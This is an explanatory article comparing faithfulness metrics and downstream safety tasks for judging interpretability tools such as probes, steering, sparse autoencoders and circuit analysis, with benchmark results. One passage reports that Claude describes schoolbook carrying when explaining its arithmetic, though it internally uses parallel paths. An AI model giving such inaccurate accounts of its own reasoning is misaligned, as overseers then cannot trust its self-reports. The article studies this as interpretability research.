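# Should Interpretability Tools Be Judged on Downstream Safety Tasks or on Faithfulness?

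## What are the two ways of judging an interpretability tool?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers set automatically during training. Its developers cannot tell from these numbers why it gives one answer rather than another, so researchers have built tools that read or change what happens inside the model.

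Researchers disagree about how to judge interpretability tools. One approach is to score a tool on *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately its explanation reflects the computation that produces the model's output. The other is to score it on a *downstream task*, a practical job with a checkable result, such as spotting requests for dangerous help or finding a model's hidden goal. The choice matters most in AI safety, where a team may rely on such a tool when deciding whether to release a model.

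### The tools, shown on one refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. It will advertise either substance on its own. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces what happens inside the model when it refuses.

A language model splits text into short pieces and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers called the *activation*. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. One feature might respond to mentions of bleach, and another to harmful requests of any kind. The idea is useful but imprecise, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

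A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects activations from requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · x + b* is positive for the harmful ones, where *x* is the activation. A good probe will flag the bleach advertisement. Its success shows that the activations contain information about harm, but not whether the model uses that information when it refuses.

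*Steering* changes the activation instead of reading it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common method, in which researchers average the activations over prompts that call for a refusal, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction *r*. During a new conversation, the researcher replaces the activation *x* with *x + αr*, where *α* sets the strength. If this is done while the model reads a request to advertise bleach alone, the model may refuse to write an advertisement it would otherwise have written. The paper uses such experiments to check that the direction is relevant to refusal, but does not claim that the direction mediates ordinary refusals.

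Unlike both of these methods, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to rebuild each activation closely as a weighted sum of only a few of them. For the bleach request, a small fraction of the dictionary would be active. A researcher (or another model) then looks at other texts that activate the same directions and gives each direction a label, perhaps "harmful request", which can be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training objective doesn't require the directions to be readable.

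A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher believes carries out a particular behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit behind the bleach refusal by working backwards from the word "I", since Claude tends to open its refusals with "I apologize". Across a wider range of harmful requests, they found that features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests in general, which promote a refusal. They traced these connections in a substitute network of 30 million features that imitates parts of the original, so the resulting diagram is only a hypothesis about Claude itself.

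Researchers test a hypothesis of this kind by intervening on the original model. *Ablation* replaces an internal signal with zero or an average, and *patching* replaces it with the value it takes on another input. If the model's answer changes as the diagram predicts, that is evidence for the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their diagrams on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

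### Faithfulness is not plausibility

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which built on earlier work to separate faithfulness from *plausibility*. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's real reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still starts from this distinction.

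If asked why it turned down the advertisement, the chatbot might answer that bleach and ammonia release a toxic gas. The chemistry is right and the answer sounds plausible, but it may not be why the model refused. The model might have refused because the words "bleach" and "ammonia" often appear together in safety warnings, without any internal step that represents a gas.

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude internally uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit.

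Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it can lead the judge to trust the prediction without good reason. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

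They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. It is better to establish whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

Faithfulness can be measured in several ways, and the measures can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of three existing measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They attribute this to the general definition of faithfulness, which leaves some choices open, such as which changes to the input should count, and each measure makes those choices differently. They studied explanations that point to important parts of the input, so the proof does not automatically apply to circuits, but there too a faithfulness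 score of 0.9 means little unless one knows what the test was. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated margin of error.

### Tasks, baselines and uplift

Scoring a tool on a task looks simpler. The tool sorts a collection of requests, half of them harmful, and the evaluator counts how many it gets right. To judge whether the tool was worth building, a safety team also needs to know whether something cheaper might have done as well. The relevant figure is *uplift*, the score with the tool minus the score of the best available method without it. If a probe sorts 80% of the requests correctly and a second chatbot asked to read each request manages 78%, the uplift is two percentage points. If the second chatbot manages 85%, the uplift is minus five points, and the probe needs some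 other advantage, such as lower cost.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, complain that the field has been "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with one another. They want comparisons with ordinary techniques such as prompting (giving the model better instructions) and fine-tuning (training it a little further). Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now measures its progress on *proxy tasks*, which researchers can run today as substitutes for future safety problems.

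### An older division, and the gap in it

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts an explanation in front of people doing the real job, for instance doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether they do it better.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the job. Lay volunteers might pick the better of two explanations, or use an explanation to predict the model's output.
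- **Functionally grounded** evaluation uses no people. A formal property, such as how few variables a model uses, stands in for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this a "proxy task", which is close to the opposite of what Google DeepMind's team means by the phrase.

Faithfulness scores computed by intervening on a model are functionally grounded. Automated safety tests are harder to classify. Testing a probe that sorts harmful requests, for example, involves no human subjects, but the probe performs a task that people need done.

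Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the classes to inform one another, so that performance on formal measures would reflect performance in real settings. They listed the choice of measure for each application as an open problem. If somebody had solved it, little of the debate would remain, because a team could use the formal score, which is easier to compute, to predict the practical one. Few researchers tested on real applications, so evidence of how well formal scores predict practical ones was also hard to get. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of work on language models, found application-grounded evaluation rare and attributed this to the time it takes.

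Inferring understanding from usefulness is no safer than the reverse. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers often assumed a system must be somehow interpretable if it was useful in an application. Jacovi and Goldberg give a hypothetical counterexample, in which a tool highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own results improve, even though everything the tool tells them about the model's reasoning is false by design.

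### How two tools can swap places

The same split can arise between two tools that a safety team might seriously consider. In this made-up example, tool A is a circuit diagram of the model's refusal mechanism and tool B is a probe for harmful requests. Each tool's faithfulness score is the share of interventions for which its account correctly predicts the effect on the model's refusals. Its detection score is the share of requests it correctly sorts as harmful or harmless, in a set where half are harmful. A prompted chatbot gets a detection score of 0.75.

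| | Faithfulness | Detection | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| Tool B | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.05 |

Neither result is necessarily a mistake. Tool A traces what makes the model refuse, so a harmful request that the model fails to detect may not show up in the diagram. Tool B can use anything in the activations that correlates with harm, whether or not the refusal depends on it.

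Tool A's score lets the team say which parts of the model produce refusals on requests like those in the test, and what will probably happen if someone alters those parts. That would help the team judge whether the model responds to the danger itself or to particular wording. It would be reckless to use A as a filter, since guessing would score 0.5. The team can use Tool B as a filter on requests like those in the test, with the measured error rate. But B's score doesn't show why the model refuses, or guarantee that B will keep working when people word their requests differently.

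Real models sometimes represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of harm. A tool could therefore detect harm very well and still give a poor description of how the model refuses.

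In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports a wider gap in the model OLMo-3. A probe read moral content from the model's activations with 100% accuracy at all 25 training stages he examined. He then patched increasingly large slices of that moral information between matched requests and measured how much of the change in refusal each slice produced. The effect levelled off after a single direction, which represented harm, and about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information. The causal result rests on 42 pairs of requests in one model, and in a similar comparison a Llama model's refusals did draw on broad moral content. The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses therefore varies between models, so researchers have to measure it each time.

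### Four scores that people run together

"Faithfulness or usefulness" is too coarse a choice for reading the evidence, because papers report at least four different things.

| Score | What it compares | In the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to a mechanism | The explanation with the computation behind the output | Changing the parts in the diagram alters the refusal as the diagram predicts |
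| Fidelity of reconstruction | A rebuilt activation, or the predictions that follow from it, with the original | The SAE rebuilds the activations for the bleach request closely |
| Plausibility | The explanation with what people find convincing | A reader accepts "the mixture gives off a toxic gas" as the reason |
| Usefulness | Results on a job with the tool and without it | The tool catches harmful requests that a prompted chatbot misses |

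Orgad and colleagues make some of the same distinctions. They list mechanistic faithfulness separately from advantage over standard methods, and add that an accurate explanation may still be unusable.

Fidelity is the score most easily mistaken for faithfulness, since both compare something with the model and neither needs human judges. Šekrst and Geld show where the two differ, using the *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that Anthropic introduced in 2026. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and another copy turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, the versions for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8.

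Šekrst and Geld object that the English description only has to *identify* the activation. A library shelf mark is enough to find the right book, but it contains almost no information about the plot. Similarly, a phrase could be enough to recover the right activation while misdescribing what that activation does in the model. The reconstruction score therefore cannot establish that the descriptions are accurate, and researchers have to check them with a test that does not depend on the explanation, such as an intervention. This argument does not prove that the descriptions are wrong, and Anthropic backed its own case studies with other methods.

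Disagreements between scores also need careful interpretation. If an SAE rebuilds activations more accurately than its rival but detects harmful requests less well, it has higher fidelity but is less useful for that task. Neither score measures whether either SAE describes the mechanism behind the model's refusals.

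## How is faithfulness measured?

Researchers mostly measure faithfulness by disabling every part of a model except those they claim produce some behaviour, then checking whether the behaviour remains. The simplest case of this test is for circuits.

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers call this skill indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. The task has been a standard test case since.

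### Testing a circuit, step by step

The usual test of such a claim has four steps.

1. List what to keep, either as components, such as attention heads, or as connections between them. Connections allow a finer test, because cutting one stops a head from influencing a single later component, while removing the head stops it from influencing all of them.
2. Pick a replacement for every signal outside the circuit.
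3. Run the model on the original prompts. The components in the circuit compute as usual, except that some of their inputs are now replacements.
4. Compare the output with that of the intact model.

The simplest replacement is zero, but *zero ablation* can disrupt the model because zero is not a neutral value. If a head always outputs about 5, later layers may depend on that, and a 0 can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Mean ablation* uses the head's average output over a set of prompts, which removes whatever differs between those prompts and leaves what they share. *Resample ablation*, a form of patching, uses the head's output on another prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names, so the replacement is at least a value the model produces. A few studies add random noise to the input instead.

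This choice affects what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, a circuit for the Mary and John sentence must include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, because it is the same in every prompt, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues that neither is the correct test in general. Researchers have to decide which of the two tasks they want to explain.

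Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two measured faithfulness with the same settings. Under Wang and colleagues' settings, their circuit scored 87%, where 100% matches the full model. Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole heads, which they consider closer to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, but the median score rose well above 100%.

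### From outputs to a score

Before it picks a word, a language model gives every candidate a raw score called a *logit*. For the sentence above, a natural measure *m* is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose that this difference is 4.0 in the intact model *M*, 3.4 when only the circuit *C* works normally, and 0.4 when the researcher ablates everything (written ∅). The normalised faithfulness score is

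(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) = (3.4 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83

The circuit recovers 83% of the gap between a disabled model and an intact one. The disabled model still leans slightly towards "Mary", and measuring the gap avoids crediting the circuit with that lean. Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's result by the intact model's, which would give 85% here.

The score can go above 1. If the circuit on its own produced a difference of 4.6, it would score 1.17, probably because some of the components left out normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. The circuit would then favor "Mary" more strongly than the model does, so it would describe the model less accurately than a circuit that scored 1.

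Even the choice to average before or after dividing can change the result. If the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 0.89. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 1.38, because the circuit doubles a very small difference on the second prompt. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the real circuit. They also found that the circuit's score varied widely from prompt to prompt, so it matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

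Another common score compares the full list of probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, define it as the negative *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, averaged over prompts:

F(C) = −average of Σ p_M(w) · log( p_M(w) / p_C(w) )

Here *p_M(w)* is the intact model's probability for the word *w*, *p_C(w)* is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all words. A perfect match scores 0, and any mismatch gives a negative score. If the model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, a circuit that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 scores about −0.03, and a circuit that splits them evenly scores about −0.19. The KL score includes every word, unlike the logit difference, which uses only two. But it has no natural scale, so a score of −0.19 is hard to interpret without scores from other circuits. Geng and colleagues also found that the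 KL score is sometimes higher for the circuit that reproduces the model's answers less well.

Different faithfulness tests can give the same circuit very different scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports three circuits for indirect object identification, found by three closely related search methods. All three scored a perfect 1.000 on a patching test, but when the software kept each circuit and set everything else to zero, they scored 0.883, 0.698 and 0.217.

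### Completeness and minimality

Keeping every part of the model guarantees a faithfulness score of exactly 1, so Wang and colleagues used two further criteria.

To measure *completeness*, the researcher instead ablates the circuit, keeps the rest of the model, and applies the same formula. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the rest should do no better than a fully disabled model, so the ideal score is 0. In the example above, a remaining logit difference of 0.9 would give (0.9 − 0.4) / 3.6, or about 0.14. A remaining difference of 2.2 would give 0.5, meaning that the model keeps half of its performance above the disabled baseline without the supposed mechanism, perhaps because it has a backup that the researcher missed.

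*Minimality* requires every part of the circuit to contribute. Many studies use size as a rough substitute and report what fraction of the model's connections the circuit contains.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the criteria together to study how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The parents". They ranked the model's neurons (the individual units inside its layers) by estimated importance, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average values. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is a strong result for a narrow skill. The sentences follow four templates, and the evaluation used 40 held-out pairs for each.

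It is also useful to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets. This test is easy to pass, though, because a random set of connections will rarely form a working path from input to output.

For their own circuit, Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

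### Testing what a component does

All of these scores measure whether a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour. An explanation usually includes further claims, for example that a certain head sends later layers the repeated name's position in the sentence and no other information about the name.

*Causal scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests such claims by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the claim is true, then checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same. If the head carries only the position of the repeated name, a researcher should be able to replace its activation with one from any other sentence where the repeated name is in the same position. That sentence could repeat "Tom" instead of "John", and the model should still answer "Mary". If performance drops, the model was using something the hypothesis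 left out, such as the name itself.

This is much stricter than keeping a circuit and ablating the rest, because the replacements also happen inside the circuit. A rigorous version treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. The hypothesis that every detail of the model matters also always passes, because it allows no replacements, so researchers need a separate way to favour specific explanations over vague ones.

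An *interchange intervention* tests whether a named variable in a proposed algorithm sits where the explanation puts it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate it with 17 + 25. In the schoolbook method, 7 and 5 make 12, so a pupil writes 2, carries 1 and arrives at 42. Suppose a researcher believes that a language model does the same and stores the carried digit in two particular directions of an activation. To test this, the researcher

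1. runs the model on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, and records the values along those two directions;
2. runs the model on 17 + 25 and overwrites the two directions with the recorded values;
3. works out what the schoolbook method would give for 17 + 25 if the carried digit were 0, which is 32.

If the model also answers 32, the trial is a success. The share of successful trials is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

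The choice of trials matters. Suppose the variable is a city's continent, and the prompt is "Paris is on the continent of". Replacing the model's entire representation of Paris with its representation of Tokyo would change the answer to Asia, as predicted, but it would also change the country and language. So in half of the trials for such variables, Mueller and colleagues ask about an attribute that the intervention should not change.

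Researchers seldom know in advance which directions to overwrite, so they usually use *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find them. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, DAS leaves the model unchanged and learns a new set of axes for its activations, so that the proposed variable occupies a few of them. Researchers then measure accuracy on interventions that DAS did not train on.

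A low accuracy is hard to interpret because the model may not use the proposed algorithm, or may use it somewhere nobody looked. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* concedes that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses can miss a structure that exists. The structure may also be absent, as when researchers look for a carried digit in a model that adds numbers. Anthropic found that Claude adds along two parallel paths, so some models may have no carried digit to find.

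Geiger (2025) treats circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, DAS, SAEs and steering as special cases of a single theory, *causal abstraction*. In that theory, a simple algorithm explains a network to the extent that matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually evaluate SAEs on fidelity instead. An SAE rebuilds each activation *x* as an approximation *x̂*. The *reconstruction error* is the squared distance between the two, ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over activations. Researchers often divide it by the variance of the activations, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

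An SAE's reconstruction error is only meaningful alongside its *sparsity*, usually the average number of features active at a time. An SAE that uses 200 features per activation should reconstruct it more accurately than one that uses 50, so a lower error doesn't by itself make it the better SAE. Researchers therefore compare errors at the same sparsity, or plot error against sparsity.

Reconstruction error treats all inaccuracies of the same size alike, although some matter to the model far more than others. *Loss recovered* is meant to correct for this. The researcher replaces the model's activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones, lets the model continue, and measures its loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next piece of text. Suppose that the loss is 3.0 normally, 9.0 when the researcher ablates the layer's activations, and 3.3 with the SAE's version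 in their place. Then

loss recovered = (9.0 − 3.3) / (9.0 − 3.0) = 5.7 / 6.0 = 0.95

It is tempting to read this as "the SAE captures 95% of what the model does", but there are several reasons not to.

Setting a whole layer's activations to zero is an extreme baseline because it damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good in comparison. If the baseline were mean ablation, and that raised the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE with its loss of 3.3 would score 0.85.

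The missing 5% may also be large in practice. Losses are usually measured in natural logarithms, so a loss of 3.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 5.0%. At a loss of 3.3, the probability falls to 3.7%, a drop of about a quarter. Developers would not accept a new version of a model that was that much worse.

The score is also an average over ordinary text. If requests for dangerous help make up one text in ten thousand, an SAE could lose everything the model represents about those requests and still score 0.95. Even a perfect score would measure only fidelity, not faithfulness to a mechanism.

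Researchers can also score an SAE on a toy model whose true features they chose in advance by checking whether the SAE's directions line up with those features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an SAE with a precision of 1.00 on this test but warns that the result is only a correlation, because the SAE may have a direction that exactly matches a true feature and yet never activate it when that feature is present. The paper therefore adds an intervention, which switches off one SAE feature and checks whether the matching true feature drops in the output while the others stay the same.

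SAEs also complicate circuit tests because they leave part of each activation unexplained. In the standard set-up that Arora and colleagues used, a circuit made of SAE features may include this leftover error if it seems important enough. The circuit could then score well on faithfulness partly because of a component that nobody can interpret.

### Models with a known circuit

The tests so far compare an explanation with a model whose real mechanism nobody knows. To find out whether a search method can recover the real mechanism, researchers need to try it on models whose mechanism they already know.

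Tracr, a tool from 2023, can produce such models by compiling a short program directly into the weights of a network. These models are very unlike ordinary ones because most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic models by training new networks to imitate known circuits. During training, they applied interchange interventions to the known circuit and the new network at the same time and penalised any difference in the results. They also penalised the network whenever a component outside the intended circuit affected the answer. The collection contains 86 of these "semi-synthetic" models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit.

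A search method gives each connection an importance score, and Gupta and colleagues measured how well these scores separate real connections from the rest. This measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real connection gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which cuts connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by trial and error. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand showed no clear difference between the two. ACDC was statistically tied with EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates the effect of cutting each connection from gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the model).

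These rankings may not carry over to large models, because each InterpBench model is tiny and performs one task. The training also left the gradients unusually small, which may have disadvantaged some gradient-based methods. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because the models have too few features for a meaningful test.

Even when the program a model runs is known, the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that computes, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling that connection from another input therefore changes nothing, so the circuit needs it only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resampling but compared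 their results with the correct circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for resampling instead, and adapted two of the three search methods to work on connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

InterpBench scores how well a method finds the right parts, but an explanation should also describe what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can write these descriptions.

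### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that researchers could compare methods on the same models, prompts and measures. It uses four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters, plus an InterpBench model. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. MIB has separate tracks for circuits and variables, and the variables track also includes questions about cities.

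**Circuits.** A method can look good simply because its author picked a flattering circuit size. MIB therefore computes the normalised faithfulness score *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the results in two ways:

- The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of *f* against size. Higher is better, so it rewards finding the parts that help the model get the right answer.
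- The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line *f* = 1. Zero is best, so it rewards imitating the model, including the parts that hurt its performance.

A method whose circuits scored 1.3 at every size would have an excellent CPR of 1.3 but a mediocre CMD of 0.3. In this debate, CMD is closer to what people mean by faithfulness.

EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. With Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.01 on indirect object identification and 0.22 on the harder science questions. Random circuits scored 0.74 on both tasks. Circuits found with resampling beat circuits found with mean ablation, partly because the benchmark also uses resampling to score them.

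The method that exactly measures the effect of cutting each connection, instead of estimating it, gave mixed results. It had the best CMD for GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, at 0.02. On the InterpBench model, where the right answer is known, its AUROC was 0.28, well below the 0.44 of random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given this slow method too few examples. They also point out that the effect of cutting connections one by one may not predict the effect of cutting many together.

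Later entries have improved on these results only slightly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition with circuit methods from three teams. Combining several existing methods worked well on CPR, and filtering out connections with inconsistent effects worked well on CMD, so there was no overall winner. In 2026 Arora and colleagues tested a new gradient-based method, RelP, on Llama 3.1. Its average CMD was 0.08, the same as a simple method from the original benchmark. On indirect object identification, RelP and three older methods all score 0.01, so that task is no longer useful for comparing the best methods.

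**Variables.** The other track uses interchange interventions. The benchmark overwrites some of the directions or features that a tool provides and checks whether this changes one variable as predicted. The table shows the percentage of interventions on Llama 3.1 that gave the expected answer, averaged over layers.

| Variable | DAS | Plain dimensions | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
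| Position of the right answer (multiple choice) | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |

"Plain dimensions" are the individual numbers in the activation, used without a dictionary. Mueller and colleagues call them neurons, but they are not the same units that Arora and colleagues call neurons. The SAE features came from large public collections that took considerable computing power to train, and overall they did no better than plain dimensions. The gap is smaller in some places, such as the best layer of Google's Gemma 2, where SAE features scored 72% on continents and plain dimensions scored 71%.

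DAS has an unfair advantage over SAEs in this comparison because it builds its directions from examples of the variable being tested, while SAEs train without labels. Comparing SAE features with plain dimensions is fairer, since the benchmark used the same procedure to select the relevant ones from each, and it is also more damaging to SAEs. Arora and colleagues used a different method and reached a compatible result, finding that circuits made of ordinary neurons could be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE features.

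None of the tools did well on the carried digit, and the results for Gemma 2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry at all, or may represent the digit in a form that these tools cannot pick out.

Other tools trained without labels can do better than SAEs. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, suspect that SAEs do poorly because they describe everything with single directions, which scatters complicated concepts over many features. Their alternative divides the space of activations into thousands of regions and describes each activation by its region and its offset from the region's centre. It beat SAE features on all eight combinations of model and variable that they tried, and plain dimensions on five. For continents in Gemma 2, it scored 85.7%, slightly above DAS at 84.2%, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1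 it scored 70.5%, against 91.7% for DAS. The researchers measured their own method on the benchmark's validation data and copied the other scores from Mueller and colleagues, so small differences may not be meaningful.

In the 2025 competition, the highest scores for the city variables came from extensions of DAS that can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it. On countries in Llama 3.1, they raised the average from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that the more flexible of these tools may learn to compute a variable themselves, and so appear to find one that the model does not contain. The interventions would then succeed and the score would rise, but the mechanism would be in the tool rather than the model. One possible check is to run the same tool on an untrained network, where there should be nothing to find.

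## Do faithfulness scores pick out the right mechanism?

Researchers use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, which only makes sense if the better circuit usually gets the higher score. Geng and colleagues tested this and found that the worse circuit often scores higher, especially under some kinds of ablation.

They compared circuits in pairs of the same size, since a larger circuit would have an advantage. To decide which was better, they ran both on 100 held-out prompts with resample ablation and counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including when the model was wrong. They computed faithfulness on a separate set of 100 prompts, mainly with the KL score. A pair is *misranked* if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agrees with the intact model less often.

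The study covers fourteen tasks. Ten come from InterpBench, where researchers know the mechanism because they trained it into the model. The other four use published circuits from ordinary language models. These circuits identify the indirect object of a sentence, complete acronyms, fill in documentation for Python code, or finish phrases such as "from 1741 to 17" with a later year. In the last task, called Greater-Than, any later year counts as correct, regardless of what the intact model answers.

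### Misranked circuits

In the first experiment, which used no search method, Geng and colleagues took the known circuit for each task and replaced some of its components with outside ones, from a single component up to 75% of the circuit. This produced up to 180 variants per task, all the same size. Ranking the variants by faithfulness, computed with resampling, put between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs in the wrong order, depending on the task.

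The misranking rate depended heavily on the type of ablation. On Greater-Than, it was 4.4% with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than chance. The errors were also larger with zero ablation. In misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score was less accurate than the other by an average of 25.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points under resampling.

Banning zero ablation wouldn't solve the problem. When Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit for indirect object identification with its variants, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs, while zero ablation misranked only 3.9%.

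In the second experiment, they ran four automatic search methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits each method found. Two, EAP-IG and ACDC, also appear in the InterpBench comparison. EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks from ordinary language models.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Average loss with resampling |
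|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column shows how much agreement a researcher would lose, on average, by trusting the score on a misranked pair. These losses are small enough that many of the misranked pairs were close to a tie. Each circuit ran on 100 held-out prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so on most of these tasks one percentage point is three answers out of 300.

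Some misrankings may also arise because the KL score and agreement measure different things. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.55 on another, with the rest going to "John". Circuit A gives "Mary" 0.6 and 0.55, so it chooses the same name as the model both times. Circuit B gives "Mary" 0.9 and 0.45, so it disagrees with the model on the second prompt. But A's KL score is about −0.11 and B's is about −0.01, because B's probabilities are much closer to the model's on average. The KL score therefore ranks B above A, which is hard to call an error because B is arguably the more faithful circuit.

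That can't be the whole explanation, because only the ablation changed when the misranking rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. The circuits, the KL formula and the agreement figures stayed the same. Switching to another formula also doesn't help much. On the circuits from the search methods, with resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and a similar measure based on probabilities 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for KL.

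### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues blame what they call *context distortion*. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, the parts inside it keep computing, but on inputs they might never receive in normal use.

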